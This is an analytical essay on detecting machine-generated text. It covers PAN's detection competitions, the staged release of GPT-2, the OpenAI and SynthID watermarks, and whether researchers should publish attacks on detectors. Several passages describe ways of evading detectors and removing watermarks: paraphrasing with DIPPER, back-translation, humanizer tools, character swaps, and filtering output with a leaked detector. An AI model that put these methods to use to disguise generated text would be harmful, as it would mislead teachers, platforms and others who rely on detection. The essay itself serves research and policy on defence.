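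The winning detector, by Macko, wrongly flagged 0.6% of human texts and missed 1.8% of machine texts, averaged over the parts of the test. But it missed 42% of the texts paraphrased with DIPPER. Bevendorff, Wang and colleagues advise caution about that figure because so many of the paraphrases were garbled. On average, the detectors missed more than 60% of the texts in ELOQUENT's two hardest sets, both made by translating texts into another language and back. Texts from the unfamiliar OpenAI models were not especially hard to detect, although the organizers had found one of those models difficult in earlier work.

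One entry in the published ranking flagged every human text and still came 21st of 24, ahead of the organizers' version of Binoculars, because the ranking averages five measures and leaves out the false positive rate. The organizers say eight entries beat their strongest baseline, but the eighth, from a team called "hello-world", has the same scores as that baseline in every column and was probably a copy of it.

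Hosts can also make mistakes that entrants are unlikely to spot. An error in scoring the ELOQUENT texts significantly lowered every detector's score in an earlier draft of the 2025 results. The organizers found and corrected it. They have since published data and the scoring code, so outsiders can look for other errors.

Hosting takes ongoing work. PAN's *Voight-Kampff Generative AI Detection 2025* (2025) reports that server problems delayed the submission deadline by three days. The organizers also have to find new texts, and copyright limits what they can do with them. In 2026, participants had to register and request the training data, which they could use only for research and could not share.

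For the 2026 edition, the organizers told language models to imitate particular human authors and promised surprises such as new models or unknown alterations. But the test texts would be the same kinds of writing as the training texts, so the competition can't measure how well detectors work on unfamiliar genres. PAN's page gives a submission deadline of May 7, 2026, and its leaderboard has no results.

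PAN also added a watermarking competition in 2026 that would be hard to run any other way. An entrant's program adds a watermark to an existing text, the organizers alter the text by undisclosed methods, and the program then looks for the watermark. TIRA keeps nothing between the watermarking and detection steps, so the program can't succeed by storing a record of which texts it marked. Another 2026 competition, which covers the reasoning text that language models write before they answer, runs outside TIRA and accepts files of results. That lets entrants use any hardware or commercial model, but the organizers then have to trust the files, as RAID's organizers do.

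A host could apply the same design to a private attack. Researchers would submit a detector, and the host would run it on newly attacked texts and return only the scores. If the host also returned the attacked texts, an evader could submit an essay and get back a disguised version. Even scores could help an evader with enough attempts, so the host would have to limit how often people could use the service.

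### Three decisions by AI companies

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only the smallest, 124-million-parameter version of the four. It worried that people would use the larger ones to produce fake news, impersonate others or fill social media with abuse. It released the second version in May, the third in August and the largest, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

In May, OpenAI also published sample texts from all four versions, so researchers could study the largest model's output for months before they could run it. A simple classifier was 88% accurate on text generated by unrestricted random sampling from the smallest version, but 74% accurate on text generated the same way from the largest. With the final version, OpenAI released a stronger detector, based on RoBERTa, that was about 95% accurate on the largest model's text. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged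 that this detector could help both researchers and adversaries trying to evade detection.

OpenAI watched public forums during those nine months and found people discussing misuse, but no code or other sign that they were carrying it out. It couldn't rule out secret work by governments or criminal groups, so it is unclear whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI also couldn't fully control when a model like GPT-2 became public. Two master's students at Brown University built and published one, partly to show that anyone determined enough could do it. A student in Munich also replicated GPT-2 but, after talking to other researchers, decided not to publish it.

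The detector remained useful for research after it had become a weak defence. Five years later, RAID included it among the detectors it tested. At a 5% false positive rate, it still caught 96% of GPT-2's texts but only 34% of GPT-4's.

OpenAI developed a watermark for ChatGPT's text but did not deploy it. In August 2024, it said that the watermark was very accurate and survived small changes, but that people could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. It was also concerned that a watermark might stigmatize people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Outsiders couldn't check the watermark's accuracy or weaknesses without a public version.

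In October 2024, Google published the method behind its SynthID Text watermark, along with code that other developers could use. To add the watermark as a model writes, the program draws several candidates for each word and uses a secret key to decide a series of contests between them. Someone with the key can later test whether a text contains unusually many winning words. Google reported that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally in a trial with 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot.

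Google's public code made independent tests possible, including the one in which Masrour and colleagues nearly erased the watermark with DIPPER. Their result supports OpenAI's concern about rewording, though the two companies used different methods. OpenAI did not publish its code, so its users had to rely on the company's own account of the weakness.

It's less clear how widely companies use text watermarks. Bevendorff, Fröbe and colleagues write that many AI companies now embed them. But in tests first published in 2024, Gloaguen and colleagues found no strong evidence of watermarks in several popular services. Some companies may have started using them since then, or may watermark only part of their output.

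### When secrecy protects a detector

Cryptographers assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except the key. This is called Kerckhoffs's principle, after Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. An army can change a key much more easily than it can replace a whole system. SynthID Text follows this principle in part. Google could publish the method because each user has a private key, which makes the watermark hard to find or forge. However, the key doesn't stop someone from paraphrasing the text until the watermark is gone.

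A trained detector has no key that its developer can change to restore secrecy if the weights leak. The developer may have to train a new detector, which could still share many of the old one's weaknesses. Kerckhoffs's principle is a good reason for adaptive testing, but it doesn't imply that researchers should publish every program that defeats a detector, because developers can plan for the most capable attackers without giving them a finished tool.

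Shevlane and Dafoe offer a more direct way to decide, which is to ask whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. How much it helps attackers depends on whether they would get the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. It helps defenders only if they don't already have the knowledge, they can use it, enough people work on a solution, a good solution exists, and that solution can reach everyone who needs it.

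They argue that software flaws usually meet these conditions and that AI research often doesn't. A software company can patch a program, but a social habit such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone is hard to change. They tentatively conclude that, in a significant fraction of cases, publishing AI research that could be misused will harm security more than it helps.

Text detectors fall somewhere between these examples, and the answer depends on the type of attack.

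| Condition | Script that swaps or inserts characters | Trained rewriting model |
|---|---|---|
| Could evaders get it anyway? | Yes, a beginner could write one | Partly, by paying for a humanizer |
| Could unskilled people use it? | Yes | Yes, once someone builds a website around it |
| Is there a good defence? | Cleaning the text reverses most changes | Retraining helps but can raise false alarms |
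| How quickly can the defence spread? | Quickly, because companies can update their own servers | More slowly, and customers can't check that it has happened |

By these standards, publishing a character script helps defenders more than evaders, while publishing a rewriting model is more likely to help evaders, at least until the detectors in use can recognize its output. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to matter most to people skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it, such as someone who can set up a humanizer website but can't train the model behind it.

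Researchers sometimes defend a release by saying that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because every team could use it to excuse itself. They suggest asking what decision researchers would want the whole field to make. A better argument for release is that commercial humanizers already exist, but it holds only to the extent that they are as cheap and effective as the new tool.

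Defenders also differ in how much they gain from published attacks. Large technology companies may be able to discover attacks themselves, as Shevlane and Dafoe note of Facebook. A detector company can buy humanizers and hire people to build attacks, so it may learn little from a published one. Universities and the makers of free detectors have fewer resources and are likely to learn more.

Researchers can make a release more useful for defence by publishing a remedy with the attack, such as a program that reverses a set of character swaps. For a rewriting model, the obvious remedy is a detector trained on its output, but publishing that detector could also help evaders. When Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the texts it could recognize, the remaining texts were harder to detect. An evader with the detector could filter texts the same way. Grover's detector improved after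 training on many of the remaining texts, so the remedy would need regular updates.

Shevlane and Dafoe's framework covers only deliberate misuse. It leaves out the general benefits of science, and it has no obvious place for a student whose work a detector wrongly flags, because nobody has attacked the student. Research that exposes a detector's false alarms could therefore be worth publishing even if it also helped evaders somewhat.

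### Authors' reasons and conference rules

Grover's developers argued for release with reasons familiar from computer security: malicious people could easily build such a model themselves, defenders need to know about an attack to prepare for it, and secrecy doesn't provide lasting protection. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, first criticized OpenAI's caution over GPT-2, saying that such models weren't dangerous. When his own team released a language model, he accepted that there were dangers but said that they made openness more important. He favored openness both times, so his position evidently didn't depend on whether the models were dangerous.

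More recent attack papers can be much briefer. In the abstract of *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection*, Pedrotti and colleagues say they are releasing code, models and data "to support future research on more robust MGT [machine-generated text] detection benchmarks". This is a good reason to release the data, because others can then test new detectors on the same texts. The case for releasing the models is less simple. Researchers need them to produce new texts in exactly the same style, but an evader could use them for the same purpose.

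Conference rules can influence these choices. USENIX Security, a major computer security conference, introduced a policy for 2025 that authors should share their artifacts by default and explain anything they withhold. They also have to discuss the ethics of their work. ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to the main language-processing conferences, has authors complete a checklist covering the potential risks of their research and the licences and intended uses of its artifacts.

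The USENIX approach suits attack research better because USENIX asks authors to justify anything they withhold from a release. A team could publish its attacked texts, raw scores and scoring code, and explain why it offers the rewriting model only on request. Reviewers could then ask whether someone will still answer those requests in three years, and whether a host such as TIRA could run the model instead.
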